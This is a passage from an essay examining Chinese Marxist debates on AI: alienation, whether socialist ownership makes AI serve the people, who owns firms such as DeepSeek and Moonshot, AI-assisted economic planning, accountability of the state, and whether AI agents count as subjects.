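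Wang blames capital for alienation because he thinks, as Liu Haijun does about unemployment, that AI makes workers superfluous under capitalism but could give them free time under another system. He calls the new alienation an interlude in the advance of history, and expects the cruelty of AI-driven exploitation to speed up the workers' liberation.

Wang's position is more qualified than his slogan suggests. He argues that AI will not remove alienation by itself, because people also have to change the social system that uses it. In his view, AI does not benefit everyone at the same time, and although it enriches people on the whole, it also alienates them. He writes that "in most cases" the risks of technology come from people and not from technology itself, but he does not say what the exceptions are. He also warns that relying too much on immature AI could have grave and unpredictable consequences,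 a danger that would exist no matter who owned the AI.

Sun and Wang therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Both think private ownership makes AI worse, and both expect communism to end alienation. Sun also wants people and intelligent machines to evolve together, which is similar to Wang's hopes for implants. They disagree about what problems would remain if capital disappeared. Sun thinks the logic of technology would still need to be restrained, while Wang expects little beyond ordinary problems of governance.

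Other Marxists agree with Wang about the cause. Yuan Wei of Sun Yat-sen University argues in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("AI: To Rule or Serve Human Beings?", 2021) that AI's benefits and risks both come from how it is used, which ultimately depends on the mode of production. Xiao Feng, who has also asked whether a language model is dead labour, blames the capitalist use of technology in *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* ("The Capitalisation of Digital Technology and the New Alienation of Labour", 2022). But Xiao's account of life with this technology is as bleak as Sun's. Xiao describes livestream hosts who sell feelings they do not have, fans who produce data for the platform without pay, and office workers who volunteer for exhausting hours because they fear that a machine will replace them.

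Xiao and Wang both observe that digital technology is dissolving the line between work and leisure, but they interpret this change in opposite ways. Wang welcomes it as a sign that labour is becoming something people want to do for its own sake. Xiao sees companies collecting unpaid work from people in their free time. Both blame capital for alienation, but this does not settle whether a particular evening spent on a phone is an example of it.

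### Could anything count against Wang?

A landmine is human technology too, and if it confirms human powers just as an artificial leg does, then confirming those powers is no evidence that a technology is good for people. Wang makes the claim even harder to refute by treating the work of recognising and overcoming technical risks as another extension of human essence. AI then confirms human powers whether it helps people or harms them, provided they respond to the harm.

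The theory can accommodate even changes that would leave people hardly recognisable. Wang quotes Yu Naizhong's forecast of human-machine composites, hybrids of humans with other species, and human beings without a division into sexes, all wiser and better able to dominate nature than people are now. Wang takes this as evidence that the limits of human essence are expanding. By this reasoning, Sun's worry about the boundary between people and machines also counts as support for the theory.

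The argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "human", because a species can become more powerful while most of its members become less so. Marx described this in 1844 when he wrote that labour produces intelligence, "but for the worker, stupidity". Wang quotes a passage from the same manuscripts in which Marx calls industry an open book of human powers and says that natural science, working through industry, has prepared human emancipation. The quotation stops just before Marx adds that the immediate effect had to be the completion of people's dehumanisation. For Marx, a factory could display human powers and alienate the people inside it at the same time. So even if AI confirms human powers, Sun may still be right.

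Wang's more modest claim, that AI on the whole develops people more than it diminishes them, can be tested. It would be weakened if people who use AI lost abilities they still need without gaining others. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, believes this is already happening. In *人工智能时代的社会秩序* ("Social Order in the Age of AI", 2025), he changes one character in the Chinese term for artificial intelligence to make "artificial mental impairment" (人工智残), his name for the damage people do to their own minds by misusing AI. He attributes the problem partly to the technology's structure, which concentrates capability and control in a few hands and leaves its users scattered.

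A trial in Turkey is one example of the kind of evidence that could help answer this question. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let nearly a thousand secondary-school students practise mathematics with or without AI. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students whose version gave teacher-designed hints instead of full answers did even better in practice and largely avoided the loss in the exam. A trial in one school over a few lessons cannot show what AI does to humanity, but this one shows that a tool can raise people's performance while leaving them less able on their own.

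Wang could reply that we should measure what a student can do with a chatbot, just as we judge a carpenter with her saw. This is fair if the student can keep the chatbot as the carpenter keeps her saw. But a student or writer who rents her abilities from a company can lose them if it raises the price or withdraws the model. Having a power only on someone else's terms is close to what Marx meant by alienation from the product.

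Wang's article, published months before ChatGPT, predicted that imaginative work would remain with people, but AI now does a good deal of it. This damages Wang's position less than it might seem, because Marx valued free activity for its own sake and never required people to be better at it than a machine. Amateurs still play the piano although they could listen to a recording. Wang's position depends on whether AI leaves people more time and energy for such activities, and the article gives no figures on that.

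### What is the alien force?

"Alien force" could describe AI itself, a tendency built into a technical system, or the institutions that use it, and Sun's examples differ on this. The exclusion of the digital poor is mostly institutional. Companies connect rich districts first because it is more profitable, and a government could decide to connect poor villages. Dependence is only partly institutional. If a hospital's staff have forgotten how to work without its AI system, the hospital is stuck with that system whether a company or the state owns it. The blurred boundary between people and machines comes from what the machines can do, so a publicly owned robot would blur it just as much.

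Sun quotes Marx's remark that only man himself can be the alien power over man, and comments that matters have since become mysterious and complicated. But Sun then explains that capitalists use people's data to steer them, which Marx could have accepted unchanged. Sun's remedies suggest that technology plays a larger role than this explanation gives it. Besides abolishing private ownership, Sun wants transparent algorithms, ethical review and penalties for those responsible for harmful algorithms, measures that would be unnecessary if a change of ownership were enough.

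A recommendation system supports Sun's view better than the digital poor do. Suppose the owners of a video platform train one to maximise viewing time. It may learn to show people videos that make them anxious, because anxious people keep watching, even though nobody at the company planned this or noticed it. A state broadcaster that set the same target would probably get a similar result. The owners chose the target but not the method the system learned for reaching it, so attributing the result to capital alone or to AI alone leaves out part of the cause.

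The Turkish trial supports this view. Its two chatbots used the same underlying model in the same school but had different effects on learning, so design can matter even when ownership stays the same. Wang could answer that owners choose the design, and that a company paid for each minute of use has little reason to offer hints that lead users to leave the chatbot and think for themselves.

More recent writers often combine the symptoms Sun describes with the cause Wang identifies. *数字化生存世界对人类精神的异化及其本质澄明* ("The Alienation of the Human Spirit in the World of Digital Existence", 2025) describes a duller feeling for life and weaker critical thought, and attributes both to digital capital's unpaid use of mental labour. In *人工智能时代人的多重异化问题探究* ("The Multiple Alienation of Human Beings in the Era of AI", 2025), Wu Feiyan and Zheng Yiming come closer to Sun. They discuss control by algorithms and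 the decline of face-to-face contact, and then a possible superintelligence with a mind of its own, which they think could deepen alienation further.

In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The Coming of Post-Anthropocene Civilisation and ChatGPT's Ultimate Question"), Wang Xingfu (2023) asks whether ChatGPT empowers people or is a trap in which they dethrone themselves. The idea of dethroning oneself is useful because it allows for people losing power without any single party taking it from them.

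### Automated meaning and the images people serve

Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun of Nanjing University describe a loss of this kind in *社会生产的自动化及其后果* ("The Automation of Social Production and Its Consequences", 2026). They agree that AI is in essence a tool, but they think people are trying to use it to connect and control all their other tools. They argue that anyone who designs AI for this purpose has already decided to hand over some of their own control, and they expect such a tool to impose its own way of operating on society.

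Hu and Wang argue that AI automates the production of meaning, as factories earlier automated the production of goods. By meaning they have in mind the essays, pictures and conversations through which people make sense of their lives and of one another. Following the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, they argue that people now receive more information and less meaning, because the form of communication has displaced its content. Generative AI takes this further by producing images and texts that do not come directly out of anyone's life. Hu and Wang call the result "transparent nihilism", a state of society in which people still appear to communicate but convey little to one another. A small example would be an AI-generated article about a town that nobody visited to write it.

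Hu and Wang also argue that an image of society now dominates the people who produce it. Online attendance makes it easy to add famous names to an academic conference's programme. The organisers' report and social media post will describe a distinguished gathering, so it hardly matters whether anyone presents a new idea. A student who needs leave from class can show a screenshot of a teacher's approval, which proves that the teacher took responsibility but in practice relieves the teacher of it. Shoppers who want discounts have to turn up at a set time and place. Hu and Wang compare this to *shuanggui*, the procedure by which the Party detained officials under investigation.

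The image lasts partly because everybody is watching. Michel Foucault's model of modern power was a prison in which a few guards can see every inmate. The Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen added that the mass media let the many watch the few. Hu and Wang think phones have combined the two, so that everyone watches everyone. They borrow Mathiesen's term "viewer society" to describe this. When something happens in the street, bystanders film it on their phones as though recording it were their only duty. People feel constant pressure from others but have few real dealings with them. This is what Marx called alienation from other people, though here it can happen without an employer.

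Wang Shuixing describes the smartphone as widening its owner's social relations. Hu and Wang say it relieves people of missing their relatives, and also of keeping them in mind, because the relatives are always within reach. Both descriptions are plausible, but neither article offers evidence about how often each is true. Hu and Wang rely on philosophers, films and their own observation. Several of their examples require only a phone, and a person can use a language model to express something she really means. Their diagnosis fits best when nobody means anything by the text, as when a website publishes thousands of generated articles to attract advertising.

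Hu and Wang identify a form of domination that is hard to reduce to a machine or an owner. The professors who exaggerate the success of their conference are not capitalists, and many of them might prefer a good discussion. But each has a reason to keep up the image as long as the others do.

Hu and Wang conclude that people must change the mode of production and imagine a modernity different from the West's. But many of their examples come from ordinary life in China, including its universities, which are mostly public. If the mode of production means only who owns things, the conclusion does not follow from these examples. It makes more sense if the term also covers how people organise their work and judge one another's performance, as Marx's usage allows. In that case, a university could begin by changing how it judges whether a conference was successful.

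## Does socialism ensure that AI serves the people?

Hu and Wang end by calling for a change in the mode of production. Many of their colleagues believe that China has already made this change, and conclude that AI there serves the people. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. AI's harms come from the way people apply it, not from AI itself.
2. The mode of production decides how people apply it.
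3. China's mode of production is socialist.
4. Therefore AI in China serves the people.

The first premise is Marx's distinction between machinery and its capitalist application. Yuan gives the fullest defence of the second. In his account, the mode of production decides who owns AI, and the owners decide what it is for. The mode of production also shapes a society's values, which influence how people want to use AI. Under capitalism, Yuan expects firms to exploit workers and sell private data, a rich elite to turn itself into cyborgs, and rival states to build intelligent weapons. Under socialism, production serves society as a whole, which he thinks removes these great risks "at the root". People might still use AI to attack each other in personal disputes, but he considers such risks small and controllable. He credits China with an "incomparable" institutional advantage.

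Wang Shuixing makes a stronger claim in *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future* (2026), which has an unofficial English translation. He writes that algorithms in a socialist society express the collective will of the people, so AI "inevitably serves" everyone's development. Some of this certainty comes from his definition of an "intelligent society", which excludes any society with exploitation, however much AI it uses. We cannot infer from that definition what AI will do in China. Wang also weakens his claim of inevitability elsewhere in the article, where he writes that AI's benefit to humanity "depends on whether" people apply and govern it in the right way.

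Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo are more cautious. They think the outcome depends on who controls AI. If workers shared the data and decided together how to develop algorithms, AI could give them free time. They conclude that China has opened a "feasible path" to the liberation of labour, but that it still involves a tension between empowerment and new forms of alienation, and needs international cooperation.

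Even if all three premises were true, Wang's conclusion would follow only if the mode of production alone determined whom AI serves. Yuan himself calls it the most fundamental of several factors, so the others could still prevent AI from serving the people under socialism.

### Harms without a profit motive

Suppose a public health service trains a model to find tumours on X-rays, using images from large city hospitals. Village clinics have older machines that produce different-looking images, and the model finds 90% of tumours in the city but only 70% in the villages. Among 1,000 villagers with tumours, it therefore misses 300 instead of 100, even though nobody has made a profit and everyone involved wanted to help. Testing the model on village images would reveal this problem, which a change of ownership would not fix.

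Yuan could answer that using the X-ray model in villages without testing it was a bad application. But if "application" covers every choice people make in designing, testing and using AI, then the first premise is true of almost any harm, and ownership is only one of many things that can go wrong. If "application" means only use for profit, the model is a counterexample to the premise.

Something similar happened with much simpler software in Australia. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. The scheme assumed that people earned their annual income evenly over the year, and it demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The government owned the system and had no shareholders, but it wanted to save money. Although a Marxist could add that Australia is a capitalist country, a socialist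 finance ministry also has a budget and could have the same motive.

### Does the mode of production decide?

Capitalist countries differ in which uses of AI they allow. The European Union bans AI systems that score people on their social behaviour when the scores lead to unfair treatment, and most emotion recognition at work. The United States has no such federal bans. These differences would be hard to explain if the mode of production determined how AI is used. Yuan's appeal to values does not explain them either, because he thinks the mode of production shapes values too.

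A Marxist can reasonably reply that firms on both sides of the Atlantic still replace workers when doing so is profitable. The second premise then becomes the claim that private owners competing for profit are under constant pressure to cut wages, collect data and release products early, and that public owners may be under less. This is plausible, but it supports a prediction about what tends to happen, not a guarantee.

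Intelligent weapons are a particular problem for Yuan's conclusion. He writes that the threat of war will last as long as capitalism exists anywhere. Socialism in one country therefore cannot remove that threat, and it gives that country's army no reason to lag behind its rivals. Wang expects socialism and capitalism to coexist for a long time. So by their premises, China has not removed the root cause of this risk.

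### Who owns China's AI companies?

China's state owns the urban land, the largest banks, the telecoms networks and most of the power grid, all of which AI companies need. But the best-known AI start-ups belong largely to their founders and private investors. WireScreen (2026), a firm that traces ownership through Chinese company filings, calculated in August that Liang Wenfeng held an 81.6% economic interest in DeepSeek's Hangzhou company. Yang Zhilin held 51.8% of the Beijing company of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot. Yan Junjie's holding vehicles own less than a quarter of MiniMax's shares but control the company because those shares carry extra votes. Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups WireScreen examined, and Alibaba in three.

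State investors have been taking a larger part in funding China's AI startups. In May, Cheng Yu reported in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (2026) that Moonshot's new shareholders included Beijing's AI investment fund and a fund under a Shanghai state group. In October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, powerful state institutions joined DeepSeek's second outside funding round. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 relayed the details in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). State investors, including China Mobile and China Life, supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan raised, up from 2% in the first round. Over both rounds, technology companies supplied about 42% of the money and state investors about 19%.

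These are shares of the money raised, not of the company. Liang led the first round himself, and *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes this as a way to secure his hold on the firm.

A small stake can give the state considerable influence. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The Wire China argues that the investment in DeepSeek is meant to coordinate the company's products with the rest of the country's AI supply chain, not only to support a national champion. Such coordination might help China depend less on foreign chips, but it gives the people who label the company's data no more say than before.

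Profit matters to these firms even when they lose money. Caixin Global (2025) reports that Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million, or about 12 yuan for every yuan of revenue. Investors usually accept such losses because they hope for large profits later. Zhipu has since sold shares in Hong Kong. The cost of building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, has led several other start-ups to give up building them.

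DeepSeek and Moonshot each belong to a founder and mostly private investors, who appoint the managers and have a claim on any profit. The managers direct employees who work for wages. In Marx's terms these are capitalist relations of production, although the companies operate in a country where the state is unusually strong. China's company law requires most firms with at least 300 employees to put an employee representative on the board or the supervisory board, which gives workers a voice but not control of the company.

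The state can also change what firms do without owning them. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) describes a government that wants to lead the world in AI but binds companies to increasingly complex rules. Since 2022, platforms that use algorithms to assign work have had to protect workers' pay and rest. This rule protects workers if officials enforce it. Since 2023, providers of generative AI have also had to uphold "core socialist values", a requirement that mainly protects the Party, which defines those values.

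### The theorists' replies

The usual answer to these facts is that China is in the primary stage of socialism. The Party adopted this doctrine in 1987 to explain why a socialist country needed markets and private firms. According to the doctrine, socialism had come to a country with weak productive forces, and building them up would take at least a century from the 1950s. The constitution accordingly makes public ownership the mainstay of the economy and lets other forms of ownership develop beside it. Zhao and Mi list the social transformation of this stage among the problems that China's new "intelligent civilisation" still has to solve.

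The doctrine may justify calling China socialist, but it weakens the meaning of the word. Yuan's argument is about a society where a few people no longer own the means of production and production no longer aims mainly at private profit. In the primary stage, some of the most important AI companies do not fit this description. The third premise is true if "socialist" has the weaker meaning, but the conclusion requires the stronger one.

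Some writers set out conditions for AI to serve the people without claiming that socialism in China already meets them. In *劳动力商品化与智能时代的“知识价值论”批判* (2026), a critique of the theory that knowledge creates value, Cheng Meng of Wuhan University argues that public ownership has to free the general intellect from capital before people can move from formal to real equality. In *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗?* ("AI Has Arrived, Can Communism Be Far Behind?", 2018), the Fudan economist Kou Zonglai answers that society must first resolve the contradiction between social production and private ownership, though he tells readers they are free to treat the essay as science fiction.

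Another reply is that the Party guides capital. Wang wants to let "intelligent capital" innovate and earn a reasonable return, but stop it from expanding in a disorderly way and eroding fairness. This is sensible policy, but it fits badly with his argument elsewhere in the article that AI can be fully applied only if the state owns all the means of production, which would leave little private capital to restrain.

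Still, the Party has shown that it can restrain private companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the financial company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 the government limited children to three hours of online gaming in a normal week. Such decisions are the best evidence for Yuan's view that China can put other aims above profit. But they came from political power rather than public ownership, since the companies stayed private. They also don't show that officials will act whenever the public interest requires it.

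Liu and Li base their argument on the "new national mobilisation system", in which the state concentrates money and researchers on chosen technologies and leaves much of the rest to the market. They insist that this system is neither a technical adjustment to capitalism nor a return to the old planned economy. Their example is "East Data, West Computing", a project to send data from China's crowded east to computing centres in the west. China Mobile's fibre-optic network carries the data. They conclude that AI infrastructure has become public and that this has broken capital's monopoly on core technology.

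No single company owns a public computing network, but private companies can be its main customers, just as private lorries use public roads. Cheap public computing may make them more profitable. To support their conclusion, Liu and Li would need to show who gets the computing time, at what price, and who decides.

They also have hopes for open-source AI. Liu and Li compare open-source communities to the cooperative factories that Marx admired, where workers used the means of production for themselves. DeepSeek has published the code of several tools that help large models run efficiently, including FlashMLA, DeepEP and DeepGEMM. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a broad Chinese ecosystem of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alibaba's Qwen models are widely used abroad, and Baidu, which long kept its leading models closed, has released some of them.

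The comparison makes the companies look more democratic than they are. Workers in a cooperative decide what to make, but DeepSeek's managers decide what to publish and can stop publishing. DeepSeek's tools are also most useful to those with many expensive chips. A small manufacturer can gain a lot from a free model, but a delivery rider gains no control over dispatch software when the platform builds it on one. Liu and Li partly concede this, because they think large companies absorb open-source work into their existing monopolies. They propose social ownership of algorithms and data, which again raises the question of who owns China's AI.

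### Could AI make a planned economy work?

Public ownership helps people only if planners can find out what people need. The Soviet Union did this badly, and some Chinese authors think AI could do it well. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, promoted the idea in November 2016, when he predicted that access to all kinds of data would make the planned economy bigger over the next three decades (Public Discourse, 2021).

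Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argued in *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism* (2018) that AI offered a way out of capitalism. In private hands, he wrote, it would create a small group of data billionaires and mass unemployment, and only the state could then support everyone. He thought AI could also process enough information to replace market signals, so a planned economy "that actually works" might become possible. His slogan for the communism of the future was "Robots of the world, unite!" He wanted the state to nationalise AI and thought no private company should have exclusive control of a core AI platform, because he considered such technology as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

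Feng described Alibaba and Tencent as private companies that the state monitors and that accept social control. But he recommended much more than monitoring. By his standard, China would have to nationalise both companies, as well as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and he does not explain who would then supervise the state.

The dispute about planning goes back to 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that without markets there would be no prices, and without prices nobody could work out the best use of steel or labour. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices and correct them by trial and error. If people want 12,000 bicycles at 500 yuan and factories make only 10,000, the board raises the price. If unsold bicycles pile up, the board lowers it. Lionel Robbins objected that this would take millions of calculations. Friedrich Hayek thought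 the more basic problem was that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and no central office could collect it.

Computers have largely overcome Robbins's objection to central planning, but it is still unclear whether AI can overcome Hayek's. Acemoglu (2023), an American economist who does not want a planned economy, acknowledges that AI may have fundamentally changed the terms of Hayek's argument.

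Most Chinese proposals would combine planning with markets. Wang Binbin and Li Xiaoyan, in *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition* (2017), propose a "plan-oriented market economy", in which state firms run large internet platforms and use the data to guide industry. Li Caiyan, in *The New Industrial Revolution and the Development of 21st Century Socialism* (2023), expects big data to make planning more scientific and to compensate for the market's blindness. The economist He Da'an, in *市场型计划经济* ("A Market-Type Planned Economy", 2023), imagines a more complete version, in which firms have full information and the most advanced technology allocates most resources. He grants that the idea will have no practical significance for a long time.

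Xu Chenggang, an economist who studies institutions, rejected the idea that AI could make central planning work in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* (2018) ("AI, Industrial Revolutions and Institutions"). He argued that data about what people want come from their choices in markets, so abolishing markets would also abolish the data. A planner could successfully repeat last year's production if technology stood still, but people do not know whether they want a new product until they see it, so planners cannot find the answer in old records. Much of what an investor knows about an inventor is also "soft" information that nobody can measure or pass on. Xu also argued that a machine needs a clear goal. A firm can tell it to maximise profit, but nobody can define the welfare of a whole nation that precisely.

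Some of the limits Xu claimed for AI have not lasted. He thought science ruled out machines with a sense of smell, but in 2023 researchers trained a model to predict what a molecule smells like about as well as a typical member of a human panel. His point about markets is also weaker against Lange, who kept a market for consumer goods, than against someone who wants to abolish all markets. A planner could offer a new bicycle in twenty shops and see how it sells, as large retailers do.

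Xu is more persuasive on innovation. If a planning office has to approve every new idea, an inventor it turns down has nowhere else to go, whereas in a market the inventor can try another investor. Wang Binbin and Li Xiaoyan come close to agreeing. They write that the market economy is "regrettably" by far the most innovative system, and give this as one reason to keep it.

Even perfect planning would not ensure that AI serves the people. Lange pointed out that a planning board could calculate rationally and still follow its own bureaucrats' preferences instead of consumers'. He called the bureaucratisation of economic life "the real danger of socialism". AI might help such a board reach its goals faster, whatever they were.

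### Who checks the state?

Wang Binbin and Li Xiaoyan quote a question from the writer Andy Pollak, "who will control information technology?", and answer that in a socialist country the state can. They prefer state control to a democratic plan in which people take part directly, partly because they think a country that competes in a capitalist world market needs a strong state. Liu and Li also shift from direct participation to the state, but they don't explain why. They first say that AI can liberate people when workers decide about algorithms together, but when they discuss China, the Party and the government make the decisions on the workers' behalf.

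Left-wing critics object to this substitution. Au Loong-yu, a Marxist writer and labour activist from Hong Kong, calls China's system "bureaucratic capitalism" because officials control both the state and much of the country's capital. He developed this view before the present AI boom, but it applies easily to an AI company with state shareholders. On his account, a larger state stake would give officials more control over the company without improving its workers' position.

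The critics can point to what happens when Chinese workers try to organise. The law allows only unions that belong to the official federation, which the Party leads, and the constitution has not included a right to strike since 1982. In 2018 workers at Jasic, a welding-equipment maker in Shenzhen, tried to form a union. Police detained several of them and, later, Marxist students who had come to support them. In February 2021 police in Beijing detained Chen Guojiang, a delivery rider who ran large chat groups where riders helped each other and complained about the platforms. These cases are about labour in general and only partly about AI, but riders who cannot organise independently will find it hard to bargain over the software that sets their delivery times.

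A defender could cite the labour rulings on dismissals and AI as evidence that workers benefit from state control even if they do not exercise it. Mao thought such benefits were not enough. Li Caiyan recalls his complaint that a Soviet textbook made it sound "too easy" for people to become masters of their economy once the means of production were public. In the same notes on the textbook, Mao called the right to run the state and its enterprises the workers' most fundamental right under socialism, and wrote that their rights to work, rest and education were not guaranteed without it. This is a stricter test than Yuan's, though Mao's own government did not give workers that right in any lasting form.

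Chinese officials have already misused a public data system, and it took neither a company's orders nor a profit motive. In June 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. Many found that their Covid health codes had turned red, which barred them from public transport and could send them into quarantine. The city's disciplinary body later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without a medical reason, and it punished five officials.

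The punishments show that the Party can correct its officials, but they followed an online outcry, and the investigators belonged to the same hierarchy as the officials. Xu warned in 2018 that either a government or a monopoly could do great damage by using data to control society. In a 2026 interview, *中国与民主资本主义体系* ("China and the System of Democratic Capitalism"), he argues that industrial revolutions depend on the institutions of democratic capitalism. Marxists need not accept democratic capitalism as the remedy. Marx praised the Paris Commune of 1871 because voters could dismiss their officials at short notice, and the same principle could apply to whoever runs a public AI system. Wang Shuixing dismisses the interests of "power cliques" and privileged groups as meaningless beside the fate of humanity, but he proposes no way to remove these groups.

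### From possible to certain

Public ownership can make several good outcomes possible, but it does not guarantee them. A state that owned an AI company could accept a lower return and use the gains to shorten working hours. It could publish a model that a private owner would keep secret, or refuse to sell personal data. But it might instead spend the gains on weapons or keep the data for the police. A private company that faced strict laws and a strong union might treat people better than such a state would.

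Other harms have little to do with who owns the system. Criminals can use a public model as easily as a private one, and a system that nobody can stop would be dangerous in any country. Errors may be harder to find when the owner is also the regulator. Officials judged by how quickly they introduce AI have reason to report success, and local staff may hesitate to contradict them. Xu cites the famine of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation from 1958, as a case where institutions, not technology, blocked the flow of information. The state already controlled the grain, but local officials had exaggerated the harvests.

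The imaginary X-ray model could fail in the same way. Suppose a village doctor notices it has missed three tumours in a month. Under public ownership, no shareholder will lose money if she reports the errors. But the county may have announced the model as a success, and her manager may need it to meet the adoption target. Whether the villagers get a better model depends on whether she can report the errors safely, and whether someone outside the county tests her claim and has the power to switch the model off.

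## Can an AI be an agent on materialist premises?

An AI agent does more on its own than a model that analyzes the X-rays people give it. Suppose a water company tells an agent to buy 500 pumps by Friday as cheaply as possible. The agent compares suppliers, writes to three of them and places an order. When the supplier cancels on Wednesday, the agent finds another without asking anyone. Many Chinese Marxists would say that this system is not a subject and never could be, and an English reader may take them to mean that it is not an agent either.

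Chinese makes it easier to separate the claim that an AI is an agent from the claim that it is a subject. An AI agent is a 智能体, roughly an "intelligent entity", while the philosophical subject is a 主体. An author can therefore describe agents that plan and decide, and then deny that any machine is a subject, without sounding inconsistent. The position may still be inconsistent, depending on what exactly the author denies.

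### Four questions

Writers on this topic often merge four questions. The first is whether AI is conscious, that is, whether it experiences anything. The second is whether it is a moral subject, able to bear responsibility for what it does. The third is whether it is a subject of social practice in the Marxist sense, with its own purposes and a part in people's shared work. The fourth is whether it pursues goals effectively, choosing actions that bring about a result and finding another way when the first is blocked.

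The answers differ even in familiar cases:

| | Conscious? | Moral subject? | Subject of social practice? | Pursues goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weaver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A newborn baby | Probably | Not yet | Not yet | Barely |
| A sheepdog | Almost certainly | No | No | Yes |
| A chess program | Almost certainly not | No | No | Yes |

A sheepdog runs round and cuts off a sheep that breaks away. It herds just as well even though nobody holds it responsible for a lost lamb and its only place in the relations of production is as the farmer's property. A chess program probably experiences nothing, yet it beats almost everyone who plays it.

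### The argument from practice

In Marxist philosophy, practice is purposeful, social work on the world that also changes the people who do it. Marx wrote in *Capital* that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he builds the structure in his head first. Engels thought labour, and then speech, turned an ape's brain into a human one. On this view, people developed consciousness by working together, and each child acquires it by growing up among other people.

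The argument against AI as a subject starts from the premise that consciousness arose through social labour. On this view, AI is not part of the social relations in which people work, and enters production only as something they use. It therefore remains objectified labour, like a loom, even if it can hold a conversation.

*Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* (2026), an article in the social science journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, applies this argument to morality. It argues that people learn to form intentions, choose between values and answer to one another through material production. An AI, by contrast, is an instrument that embodies objectified knowledge. Algorithms and data determine what it does, so it has no purposes of its own. Because it is detached from the relations of production, it also cannot have the moral feelings and responsibilities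 that developed within those relations over history.

The point about algorithms is the weakest, at least for a materialist, who believes that physical causes also determine what people do. Engels wrote in *Anti-Dühring* that freedom consists in knowing natural laws and being able to make them work towards chosen ends, not in being independent of them. If human freedom is compatible with causes in the brain, the mere presence of causes in a computer cannot rule out freedom. One possible reply is that an AI never gets to choose its ends in the course of a life with other people. That is a better argument, but it relies entirely on social relations and makes no use of the point about algorithms.

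The claim about social relations is largely true of the pump-buying agent, which owns nothing, earns nothing and cannot go to prison. Suppliers answer its emails and sign contracts in response, but they are dealing with the water company, which would have to pay if the order went wrong.

The article also argues from consequences. If people treat AI as a moral subject, they will hand over moral judgements to it and gradually lose the ability to make them. They will also stop noticing who has power. When a bank's software refuses a loan and everyone blames the software, nobody asks who set its rules. The article calls this a new form of alienation. This argument concerns how people should assign responsibility, so it doesn't show what AI is, and even someone who suspected that AI was conscious could accept it.

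*The Subject Status, Rights, Responsibilities and Obligations of Intelligent Robots*, an article in East China Normal University's journal, reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. It argues that robots' autonomous behaviour has already shaken humanity's position as the only subject, and that robots may demand rights people had reserved for themselves and should then accept matching duties. But rights and duties need not come together. A sheepdog has some legal protection against cruelty but no duties, so someone could refuse to hold AI responsible for anything and still ask whether people could wrong it.

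In *知识生产不能旁落机器之手* ("Knowledge Production Must Not Fall into the Hands of Machines"), Zhang Baoming (2026), a historian at Henan University, makes a similar argument about knowledge. Zhang borrows the British historian Peter Burke's description of information as raw and knowledge as cooked, and argues that AI can supply information but only people can turn it into knowledge. Zhang cites an experiment in which a model in a simulated genetics laboratory failed to produce an original hypothesis, but newer systems have made that evidence out of date. Zhang's other example is stronger. A doctor has to sign an AI's diagnosis, however accurate it is, because somebody must answer for it. This would remain true even if the AI were right more often than the doctor, so the argument depends little on what AI can do.

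### The same sentence in two Party journals

In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscripts* published *在廓清认知迷雾中把握人工智能发展的时与势* ("Clearing Away the Fog to Grasp the Trend of AI Development") by Yang Jianlei (2026), a professor of computer science at Beihang University. Yang writes that however ingenious the algorithms and however vast the computing clusters, the essence of AI is still objectified labour and an extension of human intellect. Five weeks later *Qiushi* published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Forever Be Humanity's Tool") by Wen Ping (2026), which contains the same Chinese sentence with only the phrase "however complex the model architecture" added.

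The two journals share a publisher, so the sentence is probably a formula that one writer took from the other or both took from elsewhere. It is strong evidence of what the Party's theory editors consider correct, but it doesn't show that two people reached the same conclusion independently.

Neither article bases much of its argument on the formula. Yang Jianlei wants to dispel the myth of AI as a "quasi-subject", so that people neither panic about machines replacing them nor expect algorithms to solve everything. According to Yang, AI has no independent consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility. Earlier in the same article, however, Yang writes that machines have evolved from tools that passively execute orders into "actively collaborating agents" able to perceive and decide. Yang also expects robots to plan and carry out complex tasks in the physical world. These positions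 are consistent, because Yang denies that AI is conscious or responsible but accepts that it pursues goals.

Wen Ping's title is a demand that would be unnecessary if AI's essence guaranteed that it would remain a tool. Wen Ping fears a society in which AI decides who receives information, resources and opportunities, while the public can neither understand nor challenge it. This fear seems to imply that a thing can be objectified labour and still make decisions that matter. Wen Ping proposes laws, ethical review and penalties for negligent companies to return technology to its role as a tool, and appeals to the *Book of Changes* and to Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not an implement.

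Wen Xu, who looked for hidden labour among chatbot users, goes further in *From Large Industry to Large Models* (2025), arguing that a large model is neither an independent creator of value nor an autonomous technical agent, only a tool with which capital reorganises work. The labour theory of value implies that a model cannot create value independently, but not that it lacks autonomy, because a theory of value does not cover how long a system can work without help.

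### From "brain mechanism theory" to "control theory"

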